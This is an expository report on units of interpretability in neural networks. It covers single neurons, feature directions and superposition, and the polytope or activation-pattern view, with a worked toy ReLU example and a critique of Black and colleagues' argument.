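# Polytopes and activation patterns as units of interpretability

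## Neurons, directions and the search for a unit of meaning

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants are set by training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the quantities inside a network represent and how the network gets from an input to an output. A large language model holds billions of numbers, too many to read one by one, so researchers look for larger units that each have a meaning of their own. Most have worked with single neurons or with directions, which are combinations of neurons. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed a different unit, the polytope, which is a flat-sided region in the space of a network's internal states.

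The choice of unit matters because studying neurons one at a time reveals little about a network whose information lies along combinations of them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and calls analyses that start from the wrong unit doomed.

### Inside a network

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, then adds the products and a constant called the bias to get its pre-activation. An activation function turns the pre-activation into the neuron's output, or activation. The simplest activation function in common use is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 has a pre-activation of 4 for the inputs 3 and 1, so it outputs 4 and counts as on. For the inputs 1 and 2, its pre-activation is −1, so it outputs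 zero and is off. The bias sets a threshold, so this neuron is on only when its weighted inputs add up to more than 1.

A layer is a row of neurons that all take the same inputs. The list of their outputs is called the activation vector. For a layer of a thousand neurons, this vector is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, the activation space. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of layers in which each layer takes the outputs of the one before as its inputs. Without activation functions, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

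Most language models are transformers, which contain MLPs. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. This vector starts the residual stream, a running total that passes through the whole model. Each transformer layer adds to the stream twice. First, an attention block moves information between token positions. Then, at each position separately, an MLP block takes the stream's current vector h and adds W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ to it. W₁ and b₁ hold the weights and biases of the block's neurons, and W₂ converts their activations back to the width of the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that MLPs hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and that one MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

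The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. One could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and have a model with exactly the same behaviour. This doesn't work in the hidden layer of an MLP, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. The terms "on" and "off" therefore apply to MLP neurons but not to the stream's coordinates. The distinction is clearest for ReLU, which the original transformer used. Many newer models use smoother or gated functions, with which a neuron can be slightly on or nearly off. Llama 3, for example, uses one called SwiGLU (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

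### What a unit is for

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe reverse engineering as a cycle of breaking the network into components, forming a hypothesis about what each one does, and checking the hypothesis. They define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanism to predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical ends such as control. Combining this account with what other researchers want from a decomposition gives three tests that a unit of interpretation should pass.

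1. One meaning: the unit stands for the same thing wherever it turns up, so that a description based on some inputs holds for others.
2. Prediction: someone who knows the state of the units can say what the network will do, including on inputs that nobody has examined and after a deliberate change to a unit.
3. Brevity: the description is far shorter than the list of weights, and a person can grasp its parts one at a time and still add them up to the whole.

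The brevity test follows the aim of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which is to understand small parts of short description length in isolation and then combine the explanations. An earlier proposal in the same line, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), requires parts that are faithful to the network, few in number and simple. These requirements are close to those above, but they apply to pieces of the weights rather than states of the neurons.

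Each of the three tests is easy to pass alone, but passing all three together is hard. The complete table of weights predicts the network's behaviour perfectly but is useless as an explanation. If every input seen so far had its own unit, no unit would have two meanings, but the units would be no help with new inputs. Each candidate below passes one test in a way that makes another harder to pass.

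### Single neurons

The neuron was the natural place to begin. For about a century, neuroscientists had assumed that understanding a brain means learning what its individual cells respond to, and this approach produced results such as the 1959 description of cells in the frog's retina that detect small moving patches. Artificial networks gave similar results. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons that detect curves in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers have used as a standard test case. Their evidence is unusually thorough. Images optimised to excite one of these neurons come out as curves. If a curve is rotated, the neuron's activation gradually falls while that of a related neuron, tuned to the next angle, rises. When the researchers set weights by hand to detect curves, the result closely matched the real neurons.

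A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as a curve at a certain angle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that in current work the word may refer to a neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary or a node in a circuit, and treats this ambiguity as a sign of real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Defining features as "whatever humans find meaningful" could leave some out, since a network that predicts how proteins fold may well use a chemical property that nobody has named yet.

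Many neurons, unlike curve detectors, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Black and colleagues give the example of neuron 233 in inception5a, a late layer of the same classifier, which responds to dog noses, metal poles and perhaps boats. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues generated images that excite this neuron to check whether it detects some subtle property that cats and cars share. The images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate items, which suggests that it does not. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. One in GPT-2 Medium responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

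Polysemantic neurons fail the one-meaning test, which also makes them do worse on the other two. If we know only that neuron 233 is on, we can't tell whether the picture contains a dog or a lamp post. The description also gets longer, because a single weight connecting two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 possible relations.

That was long thought to settle the question for neurons in language models, but two results from 2026 complicate this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how few components Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They froze everything outside the chosen set at its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb form remained. About 200 MLP neurons preserved nearly all of it. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP block's output after W₂,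 where the coordinates have no special status. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from that output.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups without choosing the task in advance. From ten million prompts, they collected neurons that repeatedly matter together. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, favours words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing all six usually changes the prediction a great deal, although removing any single one does almost nothing. Those layers contain 86,016 neurons, but keeping only these six and four others that are active on nearly everything mostly preserves the prediction. Across held-out prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least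 one layer in 10.3 per cent of cases, and of twelve or more layers in 3.3 per cent.

So neurons do better on prediction and brevity than their reputation suggests, at least for some behaviours. But in these experiments, a set of neurons acting together meets these criteria. A single neuron in the set may still be ambiguous, and nobody has found such a set for the large majority of prompts.

### Directions and superposition

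A direction is a fixed linear combination of the neurons in a layer, with weights that can be positive or negative. Projecting the activation vector onto a feature's direction gives the feature's strength, and this projection is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Directions are a natural format for a network because a neuron in the next layer computes the same kind of sum as its pre-activation, so it can pick up a feature in a single step. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as though royalty and gender each had its own direction.

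Single neurons are a special case, the directions that run along the axes. If features can lie at any angle to the axes, several feature directions can have a component along the same neuron's axis, which explains why a neuron can be polysemantic. The leading explanation for this arrangement is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a network that tolerates a little overlap can represent far more features than it has neurons.

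In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them through a ReLU. When all five features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important as directions at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

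The pentagon shows why thresholds are useful. Suppose its five arrows have length 1 and stand 72 degrees apart, and one feature is present at strength 1. Reading along that feature's arrow gives 1. Reading along either neighbour gives 0.31, and along either of the two far arrows −0.81. These last readings are interference, because the other four features are absent. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero without changing the true one. Adding a bias of −0.31 before the ReLU removes the neighbours' readings too, but reduces the true feature's reading to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes in general terms how a nonlinear readout suppresses small, rare interference but also shrinks the real values.

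When two features that are not neighbours are present at once, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along the feature between them. After the same bias and ReLU, the readout is 0.31 for that absent feature and zero for the two that are present. Superposition works only as long as such coincidences are rare, which is why it appeared in the experiment only when the features were sparse.

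Thresholds can also separate a neuron's different meanings from one layer to the next. In an example from Black and colleagues, one neuron stands for cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another for dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If each contributes 1 to a later neuron for cars, whose threshold is 1.5, that neuron switches on only when both are active. Later neurons for clocks or dumbbells stay below their own thresholds.

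How much of this applies to large models is less certain than its popularity suggests. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. They regard the idea that concepts lie along directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions. In its favour, researchers have found many directions that track a recognisable concept, and adding such a direction to a model's activations often changes its behaviour as one would expect from the concept. By the prediction test, this is decent evidence for some features, but it is not evidence that every feature is a direction.

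If there are more directions than dimensions, classical methods such as principal component analysis can't find them all, because they can't return more directions than the space has dimensions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network with one very wide hidden layer. Researchers train it on a large sample of activation vectors from the model they want to study. For each vector, the SAE may switch on only a few of its many hidden units, and it must rebuild the vector as a sum of directions, one for each unit that is on. The directions for all the hidden units form the SAE's dictionary, which can run to millions of entries. Researchers label an entry by looking at the inputs that switch it on. Many entries come much closer to a single meaning than neurons do, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that SAE features are not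 the only way to decompose a model's activity.

### Regions as a third candidate

In the account of superposition, directions in activation space represent features, and the neurons' thresholds filter out interference between them. Another approach starts from the thresholds. Whether interference gets through depends on which neurons are on and which are off, and each combination defines a region of activation space called a polytope. In 2022 Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and their colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes in which the network treats its inputs in nearly the same way. Chris Olah, who had worked on both the curve detectors and the superposition experiments, listed the idea in February 2023 as an alternative to superposition, or at least another perspective on it. Black and colleagues more modestly offered it as an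 amendment to the directions view, since the two views coincide inside any single polytope.

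## Activation patterns and the polytopes they define

If we fix which neurons in a ReLU network are on and which are off, the network computes an affine map, which multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. A polytope is the set of all inputs that turn on the same neurons, so the network applies the same affine map to every input in it.

This picture is older than the 2022 proposal. Black and colleagues trace it to Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, who noted in 2010 that each ReLU unit puts a flat boundary through the input space and that N units can create 2ᴺ regions, each with its own linear model. In 2014 Razvan Pascanu, Guido Montúfar and Yoshua Bengio analyzed in more detail how many such regions a network can have. In 2018 Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk described deep networks as chains of max-affine splines, functions that take the largest of several affine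 functions at each point. A ReLU neuron is a simple case, because it outputs the larger of zero and its pre-activation.

A network with two inputs and three hidden neurons is small enough to work through completely:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃

### From patterns to regions

An input's activation pattern is a binary vector with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off, counting a pre-activation of exactly zero as off. Black and colleagues call this vector the spline code. At the input (0.4, 0.4), the three pre-activations are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2, so the pattern is 110. Running the network once produces every pre-activation, so finding the pattern takes no extra work.

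Each entry in an activation pattern corresponds to an inequality. An entry of 1 means the neuron's pre-activation is above zero, and an entry of 0 means it is zero or below. The inputs that satisfy one inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more). The neuron's incoming weights set the tilt of the boundary, and its bias shifts it. The pattern's polytope is the overlap of all these half-spaces, so it has flat sides and is convex. If two inputs share a pattern, so does every input on the straight line between them.

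In the example, the boundaries are the lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. They cut the plane into seven regions, the most that three lines can produce.

| Pattern | Inputs in the region | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 100 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ |
| 010 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₂ |
| 110 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ + x₂ |
| 101 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − 2x₂ |
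| 011 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − 2x₁ − x₂ |
| 111 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − x₂ |

Three binary digits allow eight patterns, but no input produces 001, because that would require two numbers that are both zero or negative to add up to more than 1. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) also notes that the weights of its own toy network rule out some patterns.

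The region for 110 is the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The other six regions are unbounded, so some mathematicians would not call them polytopes. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, use "polytope" only for bounded shapes and "polyhedron" for the general case. This report follows Black and colleagues in using "polytope" for both bounded and unbounded regions.

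### The affine map of one region

The output column of the table comes from a short derivation. Collect the weights into the three hidden neurons in a matrix W₁ with one row per neuron, the biases in a vector b₁, and the weights out of them in a matrix W₂. The pre-activations are W₁x + b₁. Within one region, applying ReLU to them is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix D that has the activation pattern on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere: a 1 keeps a pre-activation and a 0 deletes it. So

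y = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) = (W₂DW₁)x + W₂Db₁.

Any output bias adds to the constant term. D depends on the input, and this dependence is the network's only source of nonlinearity. Within a region, D is constant, so the matrix W₂DW₁ and the vector W₂Db₁ are constant too.

Here W₁ has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), b₁ is (0, 0, −1) and W₂ is (1, 1, −2). For pattern 110, D deletes the third neuron, so the matrix is (1, 1), the constant is 0 and y = x₁ + x₂. For pattern 111, D deletes nothing. The third neuron adds −2 times (1, 1) to the matrix and −2 times −1 to the constant, so y = 2 − x₁ − x₂. Both formulas give 1 on the boundary between the two regions, where x₁ + x₂ = 1, so the output is continuous there, although its gradient changes.

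With more layers, each ReLU layer has its own diagonal matrix, and the region's matrix is a product of alternating weight and diagonal matrices. Fixing the first layer's activation pattern makes every second-layer pre-activation an affine function of the input, so each second-layer neuron adds one linear inequality to the polytope's definition. The same holds for each later layer once the patterns of all earlier layers are fixed. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) counts one inequality per hidden neuron for each region, so describing a single region takes little computation, even when listing all of them is infeasible. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, stress that a region's affine map and its inequalities come from the same rows of weights, so the map and the region's boundaries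 are not independent. They add that the construction extends to max pooling and average pooling, which are common in image classifiers.

The example also shows why the length of an activation vector matters as well as its direction. At (0.4, 0.4) the output is 0.8. Doubling the input to (0.8, 0.8) keeps its direction the same but moves it from region 110 into region 111, and the output falls to 0.4. Along this direction, the output rises to 1 at (0.5, 0.5), returns to zero at (1, 1) and then becomes negative. Treating the direction as a feature and the length as the feature's strength would therefore predict the output correctly only up to the first boundary.

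The bias causes this. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, study networks without biases, in which every first-layer boundary passes through the origin and every region is a cone. In these networks, multiplying an input by a positive number never changes its pattern, and doubling the input doubles the output. One of their examples has three neurons in the plane, like the network above, but its three lines all cross at the origin and divide the plane into six wedges.

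### Boundaries that bend

If we add a second-layer neuron, h₄ = ReLU(y − 0.5), it switches where y = 0.5, and the table gives the equation of this boundary in each region. Inside region 110, the boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 0.5, a diagonal segment from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0). At (0.5, 0) it meets the line x₂ = 0. Below that line neuron 2 is off and y = x₁, so the boundary turns 45 degrees and runs straight down along x₁ = 0.5. At (0, 0.5), where neuron 1 switches off, it turns again and runs left along x₂ = 0.5.

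The boundary has a second piece farther out, in region 111, where the output falls as the inputs grow and passes 0.5 again along x₁ + x₂ = 1.5. This piece also bends where it crosses into 101 and 011. The neuron is on in the band between the two pieces and off on either side. No first-layer neuron can do this, because its boundary is a single flat cut. The new boundary splits every region except 000 in two, so the four neurons make 13 regions.

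Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove the general version. Apart from exceptional settings of the weights, a later neuron's boundary coincides with one hyperplane inside each region made by earlier layers, and it can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary. Each new polytope lies within a single earlier region, where the new boundary is flat, so regions stay convex even though boundaries bend. They also show that convexity holds for any piecewise linear activation function, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does. Smooth activation functions need a softened version of this scheme.

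### What flipping one neuron changes

Two polytopes on either side of a boundary have activation patterns that differ in one position, except in the special case where several neurons switch at that same boundary.

We start with one hidden layer, where wₖ is the row of weights into neuron k, bₖ is its bias and cₖ is the column of weights out of it. The product W₂DW₁ is the sum of cₖwₖ over all neurons that are on. Switching neuron k on while leaving the others as they are adds cₖwₖ to this sum and cₖbₖ to the constant, and changes nothing else. Each row of the matrix cₖwₖ is a multiple of wₖ, so the matrix has rank one, or rank zero if cₖ or wₖ is zero. This completes the proof. The flip changes how the map responds to one direction in the input, and the difference appears along one direction in the output.

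The output changes by cₖ(wₖx + bₖ), the outgoing weights times the neuron's pre-activation. The pre-activation is zero on the neuron's boundary, so the two maps agree there, as they did at x₁ + x₂ = 1.

The size of the change depends on the weights. In the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which Black and colleagues suggest for comparing polytopes, the size of cₖwₖ is the length of cₖ times the length of wₖ. In the example, neurons 1 and 2 each change the matrix by 1, and neuron 3 changes it by 2 × √2, or about 2.83. Switching neuron 3 on adds (−2, −2) to the matrix in all three places where this happens: from 100 to 101, from 010 to 011 and from 110 to 111. Finkel and colleagues call such equalities between differences bending relations. With a single output the matrix has only one row, so any change to it would have rank one at most. The rank-one restriction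 is severe in wide networks, because a map from 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million entries and a flip can't change them independently.

In a deeper network, the region's matrix can be written as UDV, where D is the diagonal matrix of the layer where the flip happens, V covers everything up to that layer's pre-activations, and U covers everything after the layer. Flipping the kth diagonal entry of D adds or subtracts column k of U times row k of V, so the change again has rank at most one. But U and V contain the diagonal matrices of the other layers, so the size of the change now depends on which neurons in those layers are on.

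How much a neuron affects the output depends on the region, and a neuron can have no effect in some regions. Suppose h₄ is the final output of the example. Switching h₄ on adds the row (1, 1) to the matrix in region 110, a change of 1.41, but adds the row (−1, −2) in region 101, a change of 2.24. While h₄ is off, flipping neuron 1 does not affect the output, because nothing downstream transmits the change.

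### What Hamming distance measures

The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ. By the previous result, if two patterns in a network with one hidden layer differ in d positions, their matrices differ by a sum of d rank-one terms. The difference therefore has rank at most d, a bound that *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025) states for any pair of patterns. The size of the difference is at most the sum of the sizes of the d terms, so nearby patterns have similar matrices if no neuron has an unusually large term.

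Black and colleagues conclude more broadly that Hamming distance corresponds to the expected distance between the transformations, provided that no neuron's weights are unusually large. The conclusion depends heavily on this condition, and even when it holds, the algebra supports only part of the claim.

The bound works in one direction only, because terms can cancel. In this small network, patterns 000 and 111 differ in all three positions, yet their matrices, (0, 0) and (−1, −1), are only 1.41 apart. Patterns 110 and 111 differ in one position, but their matrices are twice as far apart, at 2.83. Hamming distance also counts every neuron equally, whatever its weights. With one hidden layer, weighting each position by the size of its term would correct for that, but in a deeper network the right weighting would change from region to region.

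A small Hamming distance also doesn't mean that two regions are close together in the input space. Touching regions have similar patterns, but the converse can fail once there is a second layer. With h₄ included, the pattern 1100 covers the corner of the triangle where x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.5, and 1110 covers the positive inputs whose sum is at least 1.5. These patterns differ only in neuron 3, but their regions don't touch because the band where h₄ is on lies between them.

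The remaining qualifier, "in expectation", is a claim about trained networks. Only measurements can show whether typical weights are even enough, and cancellations rare enough, for Hamming distance to be a good guide. People use it regardless. For example, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compares patterns by Hamming distance when grouping the training inputs of fully connected ReLU networks. For image networks, the paper replaces the binary entries with the fraction of image positions at which each channel is on, because values tied to particular positions are too sensitive to small shifts of the image.

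### A region and a pathway

Patterns can cover one layer or several, and the choice of layers determines which space they divide. Patterns taken from layer L to layer L+K divide the space of inputs to layer L. Including more layers divides it more finely. For example, adding h₄ to the example splits region 110 into 1100 and 1101. Black and colleagues take patterns over all the layers of InceptionV1 from inception5a to the output. Inception5a is the late layer that contains the neuron for dog noses and metal poles, and these patterns divide a 40,768-dimensional space.

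The same binary vector also lists the neurons through which information can pass. It determines both the region that an activation vector lies in and the pathway that the vector takes through the following layers. Black and colleagues call this relationship between region and pathway a duality.

Alexandr and Montúfar make the pathway reading exact. A path runs from one input to one output through one neuron in each hidden layer, and its contribution is the product of the weights along it. Each entry of a region's matrix is the sum of the contributions from all paths between that input and output whose neurons are all on. In region 111 of the three-neuron network, two paths connect x₁ to y. The path through h₁ contributes 1 and the path through h₃ contributes −2, so the coefficient of x₁ is −1. In region 110, h₃ is off, so the coefficient is 1. In a network with two hidden layers of three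 neurons, nine paths connect each input to each output, and switching off one neuron in the second layer leaves six.

Within a region, the network behaves like a smaller linear network made up of the active neurons. The rank of the region's matrix can't exceed the number of active neurons in any layer, so a layer with few active neurons is a bottleneck. When a neuron switches on or off, counting the paths it opens or closes can overstate how much the matrix changes. In one of Alexandr and Montúfar's examples, switching off a first-layer neuron closes six paths between each input and each output, but the matrix changes only by a rank-one term.

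Within a transformer MLP block that uses ReLU, the activation pattern fixes one affine map from the block's input to its output. Between blocks, attention multiplies activations from different token positions together, so a pattern that spans several transformer layers no longer determines an affine map. Black and colleagues list this case as an open question.

### Linear regions and other polytopes

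Many papers use the term "linear region" where others use "activation region", but the two are not always the same. An activation region is a polytope as defined above, the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern. Hanin and Rolnick define a linear region as a connected part of the input space in which the slope of the network's output doesn't jump. Different patterns can have the same affine map, and when their activation regions are adjacent, they form a single linear region, which may not be convex.

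This happens in the example when h₄ is the only output. While h₄ is off, the output is zero whatever the first three neurons do, so four activation regions near the origin merge into one linear region, and three farther out merge into another. The six regions where h₄ is on all have different maps. That makes 13 activation regions, eight linear regions and seven distinct maps. Hanin and Rolnick prove that there are never fewer activation regions than linear regions, and that for typical weights most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so the two counts are usually close.

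Stargalla and colleagues found six commonly used definitions of a region that don't agree with one another, and they trace minor errors in earlier papers to mixing them up. Their example network has six neurons and seven activation regions, two of which are only half-lines. Under the other definitions, it has five, four or three regions.

This distinction matters when interpreting Hamming distances, because spline codes label activation regions. Two polytopes with the same map still have different codes, and those codes can differ in many positions. In the example, the patterns 0000 and 1110 differ in three of four positions, but both give an output of zero everywhere.

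The word "polytope" is also used for the pentagon and other figures in the superposition experiments by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, but those figures are unrelated to the polytopes described here. The pentagon's corners are feature directions, and their positions come from the network's weights. The polytopes of Black and colleagues are sets of vectors in activation space, and drawing one requires the neurons' thresholds but no list of features.

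## The argument for treating groups of polytopes as features

The geometry of polytopes holds for every ReLU network, trained or untrained, whatever it computes. Treating groups of polytopes as features therefore requires a further argument that links these regions to meaning. Black and colleagues published such an argument on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, on 23 September 2022, and some of the most useful objections appear in the comments. Their argument runs as follows.

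1. Scaling an activation vector can change what the network does with it, although its direction stays the same. So a direction alone doesn't determine a meaning.
2. Within one polytope, the network applies the same affine map to every vector.
3. Polytopes with similar activation patterns apply similar maps, as long as no neuron has unusually large weights.
4. Similar vectors that the network transforms in similar ways probably mean similar things.
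5. Therefore a feature is a group of nearby polytopes that apply similar maps.

### Scaling a cougar

The first premise rests on an experiment with InceptionV1. Black and colleagues multiplied an image's activation vector in a hidden layer by a constant and passed the result through the remaining layers. Scaling up the vector from a picture of a cougar changed the classification to cheetah. In a fully linear network, they argue, scaling the vector would scale all the output scores equally and leave the top class unchanged. In InceptionV1, scaling pushes some later neurons across their thresholds, which changes the direction of the vectors in later layers. The same thing happened in the three-neuron example network, where doubling an input switched on the third neuron and lowered the output.

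Biases can also cause such a change, even in a network with no activation functions and therefore no thresholds. Suppose the weights give two classes the scores 1 and 0, and the biases add 0 and 2, so the second class wins by 2 to 1. Tripling the activation vector triples only the scores from the weights, so the first class now wins by 3 to 2. InceptionV1 contains constants of this kind. The experiment therefore shows that a direction's effect depends on scale, which is all the premise requires, but it doesn't show that polytope boundaries are the cause.

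The cougar is also evidence for the directions view, because a cheetah is another big cat. Black and colleagues note that the classes a vector passes through as it grows are often related. They also agree that a feature shouldn't be expected to keep its meaning at strengths that didn't occur in training. They object that the directions view doesn't specify the range of strengths within which a direction keeps its meaning. Replying to comments on the forum, Sharkey said the experiment would surprise only someone who treats features as directions without any such limit.

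So the first premise shows that the directions view needs a supplement, and polytopes are one candidate. A commenter proposed a simpler one, measuring how much the outputs of later layers change when the vector is scaled, without counting boundaries. This also works just as well for smooth activation functions.

### From maps to meanings

For an MLP with ReLU, the second premise is a theorem. Algebra partly supports the third, since in a network with one hidden layer, each neuron that switches on or off changes the map by one rank-one term. A commenter asked how tightly this constrains neighbouring maps, and Sharkey conceded that the difference across a single boundary can be arbitrarily large if the weights are unbounded.

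Both premises also hold in a network with random weights. Another commenter argued that any ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one that has learned nothing, so a correct description in terms of polytopes is no evidence that the description helps anyone interpret the network. Only the fourth premise links regions to meaning.

Inputs can share a map without sharing a meaning. A network without activation functions has a single polytope, the whole space, and applies the same map to every input, yet its inputs don't all mean the same thing. The premise therefore needs similar vectors as well as similar maps. Black and colleagues argue that networks compute approximately smooth functions, so a small enough region of activation space contains similar vectors that the network treats in similar ways. They say this is also why nearest-neighbour search can find related items by looking for nearby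 vectors.

It is then unclear how much the polytopes contribute. Two vectors that lie close together will have similar outputs under any smooth function, whether or not it is made of flat pieces. Black and colleagues observe that a pattern also locates a vector, because its inequalities together can confine the vector to a small region. But if that is why patterns correspond to meaning, they are only a coarse record of position. To show that the boundaries themselves matter, one would have to compare pairs of vectors that are equally far apart and find that pairs separated by more boundaries differ more in meaning.

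Inputs can mean the same thing even when the network applies very different maps to them, so the converse of the fourth premise is false. In the example network, (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6) both give an output of 0.8. The map is x₁ + x₂ at the first point and 2 − x₁ − x₂ at the second, so a small increase in x₁ raises the output at the first point and lowers it at the second.

Black and colleagues expect the same in real networks. Two photographs of cats may be far apart as lists of pixel values, so the network has to apply different maps to them to bring them together in a later layer. They call this representational convergence. In representational divergence, the network moves nearby vectors far apart because their meanings differ. A concept such as "cat" can therefore occupy many separate groups of polytopes in an early layer. If each group counts as a feature, the description has to list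 the concept many times and also state that the groups belong together. This makes the description longer, and nothing in the argument offsets that in early layers.

The conclusion also doesn't specify how large a group should be. One polytope may have nearly the same map as its neighbour, and the neighbour nearly the same map as the next one, but small differences add up along the chain. Since a typical path between two polytopes crosses one boundary at a time, such chains connect regions that have nothing in common. The premises don't specify where one feature ends and the next begins, so in practice this depends on the clustering algorithm and its settings.

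The proposal is partly compatible with treating directions as features. Vectors in nearby polytopes usually point in similar directions, and within one polytope the two views coincide. Black and colleagues accept that some directions may keep their meaning across all or most polytopes, but they deny that one can assume this in advance.

### Three predictions and a doubt

Black and colleagues draw three predictions from the argument.

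1. A polysemantic direction overlaps with several groups of polytopes that each have one meaning.
2. Boundaries are denser between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class, and more generally denser between distinct features than between similar ones.
3. Boundaries mark the range within which a direction keeps its meaning, so a classifier's answer should tend to change where a scaled vector crosses a region dense with boundaries.

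They report support for the first two and partial support for the third.

As they state it, the first prediction is easier to satisfy than it seems. Under their definition, a region overlaps with a direction if the two have a nonzero inner product. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every vector has a nonzero inner product with any given direction, so an overlap is almost certain. The prediction's other claim, that each group has one meaning, could turn out to be false.

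They give two reasons for the second prediction. First, the thresholds that stop one feature in superposition from activating another through interference are themselves boundaries. Second, an affine map can't separate classes that no flat cut separates, but a ReLU can fold the data so that a later layer can separate them.

The second reason is weaker, because a fold need not lie between the classes. For example, suppose three points lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1, and the middle point belongs to one class and the outer two to another. No single threshold on the line separates the classes. The sum ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) maps the points to 1, 0 and 1, which a later neuron can separate with one threshold, but both of its boundaries lie at 0, where the middle point is. The sum ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(−x − 0.5) also works, and its boundaries, at −0.5 and 0.5, lie between the classes. So folding explains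 why a trained network needs boundaries, but not why they would lie where meanings change.

The third prediction is the most distinctive because the polytope view is supposed to derive the limit on strength from the network's weights, before anyone looks at how the answer changes. A directions view could also describe the limit if someone added it by hand after measuring it.

Black and colleagues acknowledge that the polytope view gives up a convenient unit, a direction that means the same thing everywhere, for directions that are valid only locally, in regions too numerous to list. They aren't sure whether the gains justify this, and they write that the view may offer relatively little if networks mostly use linear representations. They lean toward thinking it offers more, because superposition appears to depend on thresholds and because large networks perform far better than purely linear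 models could.

### Did the directions view ever assume linearity?

One commenter on the forum pointed out that the performance of nonlinear networks is weak evidence against the directions view. Sharkey had written that polytopes matter only for explaining what perfectly linear models can't account for. The commenter replied that the directions view had never treated networks as linear. On that view, researchers interpret directions after an activation function has been applied. The nonlinear steps between one interpretable space and the next turn meaningful directions into new ones, and researchers study circuits to work out how. A purely linear step could only recombine the directions it receives. As an example, the commenter cited a network they had analysed in these terms, which performs modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock.

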